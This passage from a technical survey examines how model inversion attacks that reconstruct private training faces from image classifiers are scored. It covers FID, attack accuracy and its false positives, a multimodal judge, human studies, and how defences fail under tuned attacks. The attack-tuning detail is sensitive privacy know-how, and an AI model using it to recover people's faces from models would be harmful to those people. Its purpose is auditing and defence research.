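Chen and colleagues report FID only for successful reconstructions. They had noticed that successful images tend to have a lower FID, and they wanted a score that gave information beyond attack accuracy. On VGG16, excluding failures leaves 21% of GMI's images and 72% of KED-MI's. This helps GMI, which has more failures, but its smaller remaining sample probably raises its FID. The net effect is unclear, and the scores are not comparable with FIDs that include every image.

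#### Precision, recall, density and coverage

An attack that generates the same image every time for a given person can still produce a varied set of images across 1,000 people. To detect this repetition, Wang and colleagues calculate four further measures for each person separately, again with Inception features, and average them over people.

All four depend on whether two images count as close. Draw a circle around each private photograph $x_j$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the person's other photographs. Let $b_{ij} = 1$ if reconstruction $i$ falls inside the circle around photograph $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then draw circles around the reconstructions in the same way, using distances between reconstructions, and let $c_{ij} = 1$ if photograph $j$ falls inside the circle around reconstruction $i$. With $N$ reconstructions and $M$ photographs,

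$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j b_{ij}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i,j} b_{ij},$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \max_i b_{ij}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \max_i c_{ij}.$$

Precision is the share of reconstructions that are close to at least one photograph, meaning that they fall inside a circle around it. Density also counts how many photographs each reconstruction is close to, so it can exceed 1. Coverage and recall both measure how much of the photographs' range the attack reproduces. Coverage is the share of photographs that have a reconstruction inside their circle, while recall is the share that fall inside a circle around a reconstruction.

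Suppose an image has only one feature. Alice's photographs lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10, the reconstructions lie at 0.5, 0.6 and 5, and $k = 1$. The circles around the first three photographs have a radius of 1, and the one around 10 has a radius of 8. Each reconstruction falls inside at least one circle, so precision is 100%. However, the reconstruction at 5 is far from every photograph and counts only because the unusual photograph at 10 has a large circle. Density is 5/3 and coverage is 75%.

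Recall is 50% because the reconstruction at 5 is 4.4 away from its nearest neighbour among the reconstructions, so its circle includes the photographs at 1 and 2. Without that one bad image, recall would be zero. GMI can therefore have high recall even when its reconstructions are scattered and show the wrong people. Wang and colleagues note that coverage is less affected by such outliers but also less sensitive to real differences, and they average recall and coverage into a single diversity score.

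### Attributes such as glasses

A reconstruction may show the wrong person but still reveal that the right one wears glasses. To measure this, the auditor trains a classifier $h$ to detect the attribute and compares its answer on each reconstruction with the true value $a(y_i)$ for the intended person:

$$\text{attribute accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[h(\hat x_i) = a(y_i)\big].$$

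In the original tests with no photograph of the victim, GMI scored 90% for glasses, compared with 78% for the inpainting baseline and 63% for the pixel search.

The measure is misleading when an attribute is rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people wear glasses. An attack that never draws glasses is right for 94% of people but reveals nothing about who wears them. Another attack might draw glasses for 48 of the 60 wearers and leave them off for 892 of the other 940. It also scores 94%, even though it exposes most of the wearers. Averaging the success rates for wearers and non-wearers gives the first attack 50% and the second 87%. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing attributes that are roughly balanced in CelebA, though glasses seem a doubtful choice on that basis.

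### The knowledge extraction score

Attack accuracy comes from a classifier trained on real photographs and tested on reconstructions. Struppek and colleagues proposed the reverse in their work on label smoothing. They train a new classifier $s$, a ResNet-50, on the reconstructions alone, using the intended classes as labels, and test it on the target's own training photographs $D$:

$$\xi_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x) = y\big].$$

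If the reconstructions contain the features that distinguish Alice from everyone else, a new classifier trained on them should recognise her in real photographs. Blurred or distorted images that the evaluation classifier happens to label as Alice should be less useful as training data.

The two scores can diverge widely. The table shows PPA's results against ResNet-152 classifiers, with 50 reconstructions per person. The defence MID limits how much information about the input reaches the output, and the defence BiDO weakens the dependence between the input and the network's internal features. Negative label smoothing penalises any confidence in the wrong classes.

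| Training of the target | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | FaceScrub: knowledge extraction | CelebA: attack accuracy | CelebA: knowledge extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 61% | 82% | 60% |
| MID | 92% | 73% | 78% | 71% |
| BiDO | 45% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| Negative label smoothing | 14% | 17% | 26% | 7% |

On FaceScrub, BiDO halves attack accuracy but lowers knowledge extraction by only two points. This may be because the new classifier can learn a face from the good half of a person's 50 images and treat the rest as noise. MID looks mildly protective when judged by attack accuracy but harmful when judged by knowledge extraction. An auditor who used only one score could misjudge either defence.

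The knowledge extraction score has no fixed scale because it depends on the new classifier's design, its starting weights and the number of images per class. *Rank Matters* (2024) uses a ResNet-152 instead of a ResNet-50 and starts it from weights trained on either MS-Celeb-1M or ImageNet. A network already trained to distinguish faces has to learn much less from the reconstructions, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

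### When the measures disagree

VMI's weight $\gamma$ gives a controlled example, because changing it leaves the generator, the target and the evaluation classifier the same. These are the results of Wang and colleagues on CelebA with StyleGAN and a Gaussian:

| γ | Attack accuracy | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 16.7 |
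| 0.001 | 56% | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 13.5 |

Accuracy falls by more than half from the second row to the third, while diversity and FID improve. Coverage is already close to its maximum, so the gain in diversity comes entirely from recall.

Precision barely reflects the loss of identity. At $\gamma = 0.1$, 82% of the images count as close to the intended person's photographs, but the evaluation classifier identifies only 23% as that person. So at least 59% of the images are close to the right photographs but are not identified as the right person. The Inception features probably depend more on pose, hair and lighting than on identity.

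The benchmark by Qiu and colleagues shows a starker disagreement, this one between attack accuracy and distance in the evaluation classifier's features. The target is a ResNet-152 trained on 224-by-224 FaceScrub images.

| Attack | Attack accuracy | Distance, evaluation classifier | Distance, FaceNet | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 7% | 135 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 120 |
| KED-MI | 25% | 144 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 125 |
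| PPA | 91% | 168 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 46 |
| IF-GMI | 82% | 263 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 48 |

Of the four attacks, GMI scores best on the evaluation classifier's distance and on recall, but worst on accuracy. FaceNet distance ranks the attacks in the same order as accuracy, except for PPA and IF-GMI. For faces, attack accuracy and FaceNet distance are therefore the most useful pair to report first. FID can then show whether the images look real.

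### The minimum to report

- Baselines. Every score needs a counterpart from the same generator without the target classifier, and another from real private photographs that the evaluation classifier has not seen. The second shows what a near-perfect attack would score.
- The number of classes, how the auditor chose them, and the number of images per class. These fix the rate of success by guessing, and they affect FID.
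- The selection rule. The report should give the number of images the attack produced, the number it kept and the criterion, with scores before and after selection.
- Uncertainty, calculated over people rather than images, with a definition of any "±". Wang and colleagues print 95% confidence intervals and Qiu and colleagues an error bar across classes. Chen and colleagues print 0.0015 beside KED-MI's 0.81 on ResNet-152 and refer only to variance across people. None of these necessarily covers the effect of retraining the target, which takes several target classifiers to measure.
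- The evaluation classifier's design, pretraining and accuracy on unseen real images. Qiu and colleagues' evaluation classifiers ranged from 92% to 99% on faces. With the X-ray evaluation classifier that Wang and colleagues used, even a set of genuine X-rays would have an "attack accuracy" of only about 50%.

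## Whether a high attack accuracy can be trusted

Attack accuracy depends on how an evaluation classifier labels generated images, and these labels can be much less reliable than its labels for photographs. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025), Ho, Koh and colleagues re-scored 27 combinations of attack, data and target classifier, and concluded that many of the images counted as successes do not show the right person. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues re-scored reconstructions with a different kind of evaluation classifier and found that the standard score can also be far too low.

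### Why two classifiers can make the same mistake

The best-known adversarial examples are Type II, in which a change too small for a person to notice alters the classifier's answer. In a Type I example, the image changes so much that a person sees something else, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Let $f$ be the classifier and $f_{\text{oracle}}$ an ideal observer who is always right. An image $x'$ is a Type I example for an original $x$ when

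$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{oracle}}(x') \neq f_{\text{oracle}}(x).$$

Ho and colleagues point out that a false positive in an inversion attack fits this definition. Suppose $x$ is a private photograph of Alice and $x'$ is a reconstruction that shows someone else. The two conditions hold if the target classifier labels both images as Alice.

The match is true by definition, so it is weak evidence about the cause. A photograph of a stranger whom the classifier mistakes for Alice also meets both conditions. More importantly, the evaluation classifier may make the same mistakes, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others trained on similar data for the same task, and the evaluation classifier learns to recognise the same people from the same photographs as the target.

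To test for transfer, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that had failed to show the right person and ran them through evaluation classifiers. As a control, they took an equal number of real faces from FFHQ and assigned each a random name from the private data. For PPA against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, an Inception-v3 evaluation classifier accepted 89% of the failed reconstructions and 0.9% of the real faces. A MaxViT evaluation classifier, which has a very different design, accepted 74% and 0.2%. For PLG-MI against a VGG16 trained on CelebA, the figures were 98% and 0%.

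The target and evaluation classifiers clearly share many errors, but the random-name control can't show why. With 530 names, a random one will match the classifier's answer about 0.2% of the time, whatever causes the errors. The baseline of public lookalikes suggested for KED-MI would be a fairer control. If the evaluation classifier also accepted most of the lookalikes, ordinary resemblance could explain the transfer without any hidden adversarial pattern.

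A high attack accuracy can include reconstructions that only resemble the target, because the evaluation classifier must assign every image to one of 530 people. Suppose a reconstruction has Alice's hair, jaw and colouring but the wrong eyes. Alice may well be the closest match of the 530, but a person asked whether the image shows her may be right to say no. The image is then a false positive, although it still reveals something about her.

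### A multimodal model as the judge

Ho and colleagues replace the evaluation classifier with a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Each query uses a single image with the reconstruction on one side, four real photographs of the intended person on the other, and a printed question asking whether they show the same person. The accompanying prompt instructs the model to act as an expert in face recognition, allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and answer only yes or no. The attack's score is the share of yes answers.

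They chose the model by testing three candidates on real FaceScrub photographs, using pairs that showed the same person and pairs that did not.

| Model | Yes to true pairs | Yes to false pairs | Refused true pairs | Refused false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5VL | 88.5% | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 17.5% | 0.1% | 79.8% | 76.9% |
| ChatGPT-5, identity wording removed | 95.2% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

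They selected Gemini 2.0. ChatGPT-5 refused because of the prompt's wording, and it did about as well as Gemini when the prompt didn't refer to identity. Gemini also works on CelebA (94.9% and 8.3%) and on dog breeds (90.1% and 1.3%).

The judge's score is fairly stable. For PPA against the FaceScrub ResNet-18, Gemini 2.0 gave 28.4% and the newer Gemini 2.5 gave 29.1%. Changing the four reference photographs moved the score by less than half a point, while rewording the question produced scores with a standard deviation of about three points. The score could still be wrong, since the two versions of Gemini may have the same biases.

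Scoring 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21, so cost is not an obstacle. But each query sends private photographs to an outside company, and an auditor may not be allowed to share them. Qwen2.5VL can run on the auditor's own computers and is only slightly less accurate on photographs.

### What the judge found

Ho and colleagues tested KED-MI, PLG-MI, PPA, IF-GMI and LOMMA (the logit loss and distilled models used together), but not GMI or VMI. The last column below, calculated from their rates, gives the share of standard successes that the judge rejects.

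| Attack and target | Private data | Public data | Evaluation classifier accepts | Judge accepts | Successes the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 73% | 70% | 29% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 42% | 38% | 60% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 63% | 55% | 44% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 99% | 74% | 26% |
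| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% | 51% |
| PPA, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% | 71% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% | 65% |
| PPA, ResNeSt-101 | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ | 82% | 75% | 19% |

Ho and colleagues also report false-positive rates of up to 99%, which are easy to misread. Each rate is the share of the judge's rejected reconstructions that the evaluation classifier counts as successes. For PLG-MI with CelebA as public data, this rate is 99%, but only about a quarter of the counted successes are false positives because the judge rejects few images.

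The judge also changes some comparisons between target classifiers. For PPA on FaceScrub, attack accuracy is 12 points lower against MaxViT than against ResNet-18, which makes MaxViT look safer, but the judge scores the two almost equally, at 30% and 28%. MaxViT may look more resistant partly because its errors transfer less well to the evaluation classifier.

A defence can look better than it is for the same reason. One defence, TL, trains only the later layers of the target on private data. It lowered PPA's attack accuracy against a ResNet-101 from 85% to 34%, but the judge's score fell only from 29% to 25%. By that score, TL mostly removed false positives and few true successes. RoLSS, a defence that removes some of the network's skip connections, looks weaker than TL by attack accuracy (43%) but stronger by the judge's score (19%).

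*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang et al.) describes false positives that the target classifier accepts but the evaluation classifier usually rejects. An undefended model's average confidence in its top answer was 0.42 for faces of people outside its training data, while a model defended with negative label smoothing averaged 0.90. Against the defended model, the search quickly reaches a false positive that gets near-maximal confidence but is still far from the intended person, and then it barely moves. So the number of false positives that inflate attack accuracy depends on how the owner trained the target as well as on the attack.

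### Working through the PPA result

Of every 1,000 reconstructions that PPA produces from the FaceScrub ResNet-18, the judge accepts 284 and rejects 716. The evaluation classifier accepts 269 of the 284 (94.58%) and 645 of the 716 (90.09%). The total is about 914 successes, which matches the reported attack accuracy of 91.4%.

The evaluation classifier's decisions are almost unrelated to the judge's. The judge accepts 28.4% of all reconstructions and 29.4% of those the evaluation classifier accepts. This could happen because the evaluation classifier accepts nearly everything the attack produces, right or wrong. But the same pattern would appear if nearly every reconstruction were good and the judge accepted 28% of them at random, so we can't tell from the counts alone which of the two is failing.

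The judge's known error rates help to narrow this down. Let $\pi$ be the true share of reconstructions that show the right person, $s$ the judge's yes rate for true matches and $r$ its yes rate for false ones. The judge's score is then $\pi s + (1-\pi) r$, so

$$\pi = \frac{\text{score} - r}{s - r}.$$

With the rates measured on FaceScrub photographs, this gives $(28.4 - 4.4)/(93.8 - 4.4)$, or 27%. The correction is small because the judge makes few mistakes on photographs.

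#### The judge's errors on reconstructions

A judge that is accurate on photographs may do worse on generated faces. To check this, Ho and colleagues had four people assess 30 images from each of ten attack setups. They kept the 215 images on which at least three of the four agreed, and treated the majority answer as correct. Gemini labelled 95.2% of the true matches as matches, but also 22.9% of the false ones, five times its error rate on photographs.

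With these rates, the estimate for PPA drops to 8%. Another comparison with human judgement in the same supplement puts the judge's false-positive rate at 15.1%, which would make the estimate 17% if the yes rate for true matches stays the same. The plausible range is therefore about 8% to 27%, all of it far below 91%.

These error rates come from a mixture of attacks, so they may not be right for PPA. They also leave out the 85 images on which people disagreed, where the judge probably makes more mistakes. Still, the judge accepted 95% of the true matches and only 23% of the false ones, so it was not answering at random on reconstructions. The human check is therefore better evidence of inflated attack accuracy than the transfer test, especially since the judge's verdicts seem to have determined which reconstructions counted as failures in that test. Several of the transfer rates in the supplement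 are identical to those calculated from the verdicts.

The human check also suggests that the evaluation classifier accepts fewer wrong reconstructions than the judge's labels indicate. It accepted 43.7% of the reconstructions that people labelled wrong. With the judge's labels, the rate was higher in 22 of the 23 setups without a defence, often by 30 points or more. Dropping the hard cases may explain part of the difference. There is good evidence that the classifier overstates the success of these attacks, but how much it does so is uncertain.

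#### KED-MI's matching totals

For KED-MI on the CelebA VGG16, the judge and the evaluation classifier disagree on 39% of 1,000 reconstructions, even though the judge's score is only four points below attack accuracy. The judge accepts 177 images that the classifier rejects and rejects 213 that the classifier accepts. If their verdicts were unrelated but had the same totals, they would disagree on 41%.

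At least one of the two must therefore be an unreliable measure of identity on these images. Their matching totals are no reason to trust either. Pairing verdicts with the wrong images would also produce this pattern, so anyone repeating the comparison should check the pairing first.

The judge may be too lenient with KED-MI's small, blurry faces. It accepts 70% of them but only 28% of PPA's sharper ones, whereas the people in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark strongly preferred PPA's images. The comparison isn't exact, because the two attacks used different private data in the judge's test. A simple control would be to test how often the judge accepts KED-MI's reconstructions of Bob as images of Alice. If it accepted 40% of these mismatched pairs, a score of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 55%. Ho and colleagues do not report this control.

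#### When the reconstruction has the wrong style

The largest gap between the two scores occurs when IF-GMI uses museum artworks as public data. The evaluation classifier accepts 72.5% of its reconstructions from the FaceScrub ResNet-18, but the judge accepts 1.6%. This casts doubt on the earlier finding that IF-GMI still works well with badly matched public data.

The judge may be too strict about faces that look painted. Its prompt allows for differences in lighting, age and hair, but not for a painted look. The judge could reject a recognisable portrait of Alice because it doesn't look like a photograph. Testing the judge on painted portraits of known people would show how much this matters.

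### Re-scoring with a robust evaluation classifier

Smith and colleagues kept the reconstructions fixed and changed how they trained the evaluation classifier. They trained a second Inception-v3 on photographs altered to make it misclassify them, with a small limit on the change to each pixel. This method, called adversarial training, pushes a network towards features that survive small changes.

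*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) gives the reason for using such a classifier. It distinguishes robust features, such as the visible shape of a face, from non-robust ones, which are faint patterns that help a classifier predict correctly but mean nothing to a person. A standard evaluation classifier may accept a reconstruction because of non-robust features, or miss a visible likeness because it relies too heavily on those features.

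The table shows how PPA's score changes for ResNet-152 targets. The AT and AT* targets were themselves trained adversarially, and AT* was trained on larger alterations.

| Target | FaceScrub: standard | FaceScrub: robust | CelebA: standard | CelebA: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82% | 46% | 46% | 52% |
| MixUp (trained on blended images) | 49% | 33% | 26% | 29% |
| AT | 68% | 93% | 42% | 71% |
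| AT* | 43% | 90% | 27% | 73% |

The jump from 43% to 90% applies only to the AT* target. For the undefended FaceScrub classifier, the robust score is 36 points lower than the standard one, which agrees with Ho and colleagues' finding that the standard score is inflated. The robust classifier is less accurate on photographs (93.3% against 96.9%), but that difference is too small to explain the drop. For the undefended CelebA classifier, the robust score is slightly higher than the standard one, so an auditor could not apply a single correction to every attack accuracy.

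The results for AT and AT* are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard classifier understates leakage when the target relies on visible features. But on FaceScrub, AT* and the robust evaluation classifier had the same kind of adversarial training, with the same limit on alterations. If similar training makes two networks share errors, as Ho and colleagues argue, the 90% could be inflated in the same way as PPA's 91% against an ordinary ResNet-18.

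FaceNet distance, a third measure, doesn't clearly support either score. The reconstructions from AT* are on average 0.85 from the nearest private photograph, compared with 0.81 for the undefended target and 0.76 for AT. By this measure, AT* leaks about as much as the undefended classifier, rather than half or twice as much. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluation classifier as ground truth. Their experiment shows that the choice of evaluation classifier can double or halve the score, even when both classifiers are accurate on photographs.

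Non-robust features may not be the main cause of false positives. Torp and colleagues trained a target to rely on them as heavily as possible. For attacks on this target, Smith and colleagues measured an accuracy on FaceScrub of 6% with the standard classifier and 4% with the robust one. If non-robust features passed easily from the target through the generator to the evaluation classifier, the standard classifier should have accepted many unrecognisable images. The generator may be unable to produce these features, or the evaluation classifier may use different ones.

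### What people say

Human judgement is the natural way to settle the disagreement, but most user studies of inversion attacks have people choose the better of two images. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), people compared reconstructions of 50 celebrities by two label-only attacks, LOKT and BREP-MI, and preferred LOKT's 64% of the time. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) asked 20 people to compare its own attack with RLB-MI, also on 50 celebrities, and they chose its reconstructions 74% of the time. Neither result measures how often the preferred image looked like the right person, because people had to choose one even if both reconstructions were poor.

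Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study that asked the yes-or-no question, in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*. They fine-tuned vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, to name the person in a photograph, and then ran an inversion attack on them. Paid online workers saw each reconstruction next to real photographs and answered the same question as the multimodal judge. The paper reports 4,240 participants for FaceScrub and 8,000 for CelebA, but these numbers probably count images rated, because the attack keeps eight images per person and both numbers are exactly eight times the number of people in the dataset.

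| Target | Private data | People | Gemini 2.0 | Evaluation classifier | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | FaceScrub | 57% | 61% | 38% | 0.73 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | FaceScrub | 57% | 48% | 15% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | FaceScrub | 54% | 32% | 13% | 1.13 |
| InternVL2.5 | FaceScrub | 53% | 55% | 25% | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | CelebA | 61% | 67% | 45% | 0.80 |

Here the evaluation classifier gives the lowest score in every row, the reverse of what Ho and colleagues found for attacks on classifiers. This fits their account of transfer. A model that writes out a name has a different task from a classifier that picks one of 530 people, so the two should share fewer errors. The result also means standard attack accuracy isn't always too high.

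The human scores themselves look unreliable. They stay between 53% and 57% on FaceScrub, although reconstructions from LLaVA score much higher than those from Qwen2.5-VL on the other three measures. Workers who clicked yes or no at random would score 50%. The study reports no results for pairs with a known answer, so readers cannot tell how many workers were looking carefully.

FaceNet distance also gives a reason to question Gemini's judgments. In this study, a weaker version of the attack on LLaVA had an average distance of 0.85, and Gemini accepted 44% of its images. Smith and colleagues measured a smaller distance, 0.81, for PPA against an undefended FaceScrub ResNet-152, yet Gemini accepted only 30% of PPA's images when Ho and colleagues tested the same kind of target. Either PPA's false positives also get small FaceNet distances, or Gemini rejects too many of PPA's images.

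Even people make mistakes when judging the identity of generated faces. *SREFI* (2017) showed 20 novices pairs of synthetic faces and asked whether both showed the same identity. They were right 82% of the time and slightly more likely to miss a true match than to accept a false one. If people judging an attack were wrong on 18% of both true and false pairs, an attack that never produced the right person would still score 18%.

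### What a large human study would add

The most useful study would have people score the same reconstructions as the evaluation classifiers and the multimodal judge, and would measure the people's own error rates at the same time. It would mix three kinds of control in with the reconstructions:

- Real photographs of the intended person, to show how often raters miss a true match.
- Reconstructions of someone else of the same sex, age group and ethnicity, to show how often they accept a false one.
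- Faces from the same generator, made without the target classifier, to show how much of the score comes from public knowledge.

A yes-or-no question leaves each rater to decide how much likeness is enough. A line-up reduces this problem. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) recruited 200 people and showed them each reconstruction with five real candidates and the option of answering that none matched. *DiffMI* asked ten people to do both tasks. They judged whether a reconstruction showed the target, much as a phone does when someone unlocks it with their face, and then picked the target from a pool, much as a witness identifies a suspect.

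The study should keep the images on which raters disagree and report them separately, because the automatic scores for those images probably need the most checking. For one attack, 300 reconstructions of 300 different people would give a standard error of roughly two to four percentage points after correcting for rater errors like those in *SREFI*. That is enough to tell whether PPA's true rate is nearer 8% or 27%, whereas Ho and colleagues' 30 images per setup are too few.

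Until such a study exists, an auditor can have a few people label a random sample of the reconstructions, along with controls, and use their answers to correct the multimodal judge's score on the rest. Each combination of attack and public dataset needs its own correction, since the judge's errors on blurry CelebA faces may be very different from those on sharp portraits.

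## Whether a low attack accuracy means the model is private

Attack accuracy gives only a lower bound on how much a model leaks, so a low score does not show that the model is private. If an attack recovers only 10% of the people in a classifier's training data, the classifier may reveal little about them, or the attack may have failed to find what the classifier reveals. Low scores are hardest to interpret for classifiers trained to resist inversion, because that training often changes the gradients that the attack follows.

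### The main defences

Model owners can choose from several training methods that aim to lower attack accuracy:

- MID, from *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020), penalises the mutual information between the input and the prediction, which is how much one reveals about the other.
- BiDO weakens the dependence between the input and the network's internal features, while strengthening the dependence between those features and the output.
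- Negative label smoothing makes the classifier extremely confident.
- Transfer learning (TL) trains only the network's later layers on the private photographs.
- Trap-MID teaches the classifier to respond to a faint artificial pattern for each person, so that the search finds the pattern instead of the face.
- Random erasing (MIDRE) blanks out part of each training photograph, so that the classifier sees fewer complete faces.

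None of these comes with a guarantee that inversion will fail. Differential privacy formally guarantees a limit on how much any one training record can affect the model, but the MID paper argues that it cannot stop inversion while leaving the model reasonably accurate.

### Defences that stop only some attacks

In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen (2024) trained five VGG16 classifiers on CelebA with each of four defences and five with none. The table gives average accuracies. The last column is for KED-MI with Nguyen and colleagues' logit loss and distilled student models.

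| Defence | Test accuracy | GMI | KED-MI | PLG-MI | KED-MI, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 14% | 56% | 96% | 79% |
| MID | 78% | 10% | 53% | 93% | 68% |
| BiDO | 79% | 5% | 35% | 89% | 64% |
| Negative label smoothing | 82% | 8% | 32% | 89% | 78% |
| Trap-MID | 81% | 0.2% | 9% | 6% | 61% |

PLG-MI reaches 89% attack accuracy against both BiDO and negative label smoothing, although an auditor who ran only GMI and KED-MI would conclude that these defenses removed much of the leakage. The 89% for negative label smoothing may be inflated, because the reconstructions are unrealistic (FID 69, compared with 13 for the undefended classifiers). Struppek and colleagues saw the same problem in their own PLG-MI test and say the attack partly collapsed into an adversarial example.

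Trap-MID stops PLG-MI but not the repaired KED-MI. The model's owner builds a trapdoor for Alice by blending a faint pattern $k$ into photographs of other people, $x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha k$, and training the classifier to label the results as Alice. Liu and Chen prove that, under an ideal attacker's distribution, the average log-probability of the patterned images exceeds that of the private photographs by at least $\delta - \varepsilon$. Here $\delta$ is how much better the classifier predicts the label from patterned images than from private ones, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far patterned images differ statistically from ordinary ones. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on every patterned image and 0.8 on every private one, $\delta$ is 0.21. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, patterned images are at least 1.2 times as probable as private ones on geometric average.

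The pattern is a decoy, and the classifier still has to recognise Alice's real face. Liu and Chen found signs of the pattern in 79% of PLG-MI's reconstructions, using a test that flags 5% of ordinary photographs. The repaired KED-MI trains its student networks on public images that contain no patterns, so the students are unlikely to learn the trapdoor. This probably explains why attack accuracy rises from 9% to 61%.

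Trap-MID's protection also varies between training runs. KED-MI's average attack accuracy of 9% has a standard deviation of nine points across the five classifiers, so an auditor cannot assume that a newly trained model will resist the attack as well as the last one did.

### Changing only the loss and the step size

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tested whether defences still work after a small change to the attack. They ran PPA with its published settings, then replaced its loss and increased its step size, keeping the generator and target classifiers fixed. The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 classifiers, first with the published settings and then with whichever setting worked best.

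| Training of the target | FaceScrub: published | FaceScrub: best | CelebA: published | CelebA: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| Transfer learning | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Random erasing | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
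| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |

The gains come from a better search. A defence can make the attack's loss nearly flat, so that its gradient gives little guidance, or create small dips where the search gets stuck. A loss that keeps its slope at high confidence gives the search a useful gradient, and larger steps can carry it out of a dip. Neither change affects what the classifier has learned, so the extra information was already recoverable from it.

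The undefended classifier also leaks more under the adapted attack, so defended and undefended classifiers should be compared under the strongest attack on each. On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing seemed to lower attack accuracy by 72 points, but the reduction is only 28 points in this comparison. For Trap-MID, it shrinks from 42 points to 10. Transfer learning does best of the defences in the table, with a reduction of 51 points. On CelebA, a classifier defended with MID leaks more than an undefended one.

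False positives probably don't explain these gains. For negative label smoothing on FaceScrub, the average FaceNet distance to the nearest private photograph fell from 1.22 to 0.80, which is about the distance for the undefended classifier under the published attack. Attack accuracy measured with a robust evaluation classifier also rose, from 7% to 48%.

Struppek and colleagues tried other losses and step sizes when they proposed negative label smoothing but, according to Smith and colleagues, never combined the two changes that later broke the defense.

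No single setting is best for every attack. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, leakage rose for only three of 13 kinds of target. Attack accuracy rose from 9% to 53% against the model trained with negative label smoothing, but fell from 98% to 91% or lower against the undefended classifier. Yet with its published settings, IF-GMI reached 76% against the Mixup model and 63% against Trap-MID, well above PPA's published results, so an auditor can learn a lot by running a second attack.

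### Searches that stop too early

Struppek and colleagues used a classifier of two-dimensional points to illustrate one way a search can fail. They started from a point in one class and moved it until the classifier was 95% confident that it belonged to another. This took 763 steps with ordinary training and 53 with negative label smoothing. In the second case, the point ended barely past the boundary between the classes, far from any training data.

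Negative smoothing has this effect because it sets training targets that no probability can reach. With a smoothing factor of −0.05 and 1,000 people, the target is about 1.05 for the right person and slightly below zero for everyone else. The gradient for the right person's logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so it never reaches zero, and training keeps pushing the logits apart.

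In *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers trained with BiDO or random erasing are overconfident about strangers, as are those trained with negative label smoothing. Average confidence on strangers' photographs was 0.60 with BiDO and 0.88 with random erasing, compared with 0.42 for an undefended classifier. An attack starts from random faces, which are also strangers to the classifier. Against all three defences, the target probability therefore nears 1 and the gradient fades before the face resembles the intended person.

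Among eight versions of each defence with similar test accuracy, attack accuracy was lower for versions that were more confident about people outside their training data. The correlations were between −0.91 and −0.96.

#### The temperature test

To test whether confidence causes the resistance, Zhang and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Suppose a stranger's face has a logit of 20 for Alice, a much better likeness has 40, and the other 529 people have logits of 0. Both faces get a probability of almost exactly 1, so the search gains almost nothing by moving from the first to the second. At $T = 5$ the probabilities become 9% and 85%. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the logits, so the classifier still gives every photograph the same label as before.

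Raising $T$ from 4 to 35 lowered a defended model's average confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Making an undefended classifier more confident lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. An attacker with white-box access can also rescale the logits, so a defence that depends on overconfidence alone offers little protection.

I am less sure that the test confirms the explanation about gradients. PPA's usual Poincaré loss normalises the logits, which cancels the temperature $T$. Zhang and colleagues give this loss as their general setting. If they used it here, the temperature could only have affected which starting codes and final images the attack selected. That effect seems too small to explain a 55-point jump, because Struppek and colleagues found that negative label smoothing mainly disrupts the search. From the same starting codes, the search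 reached 83% on an ordinary classifier and 17% on one trained with negative label smoothing. The temperature test may therefore have used a different loss.

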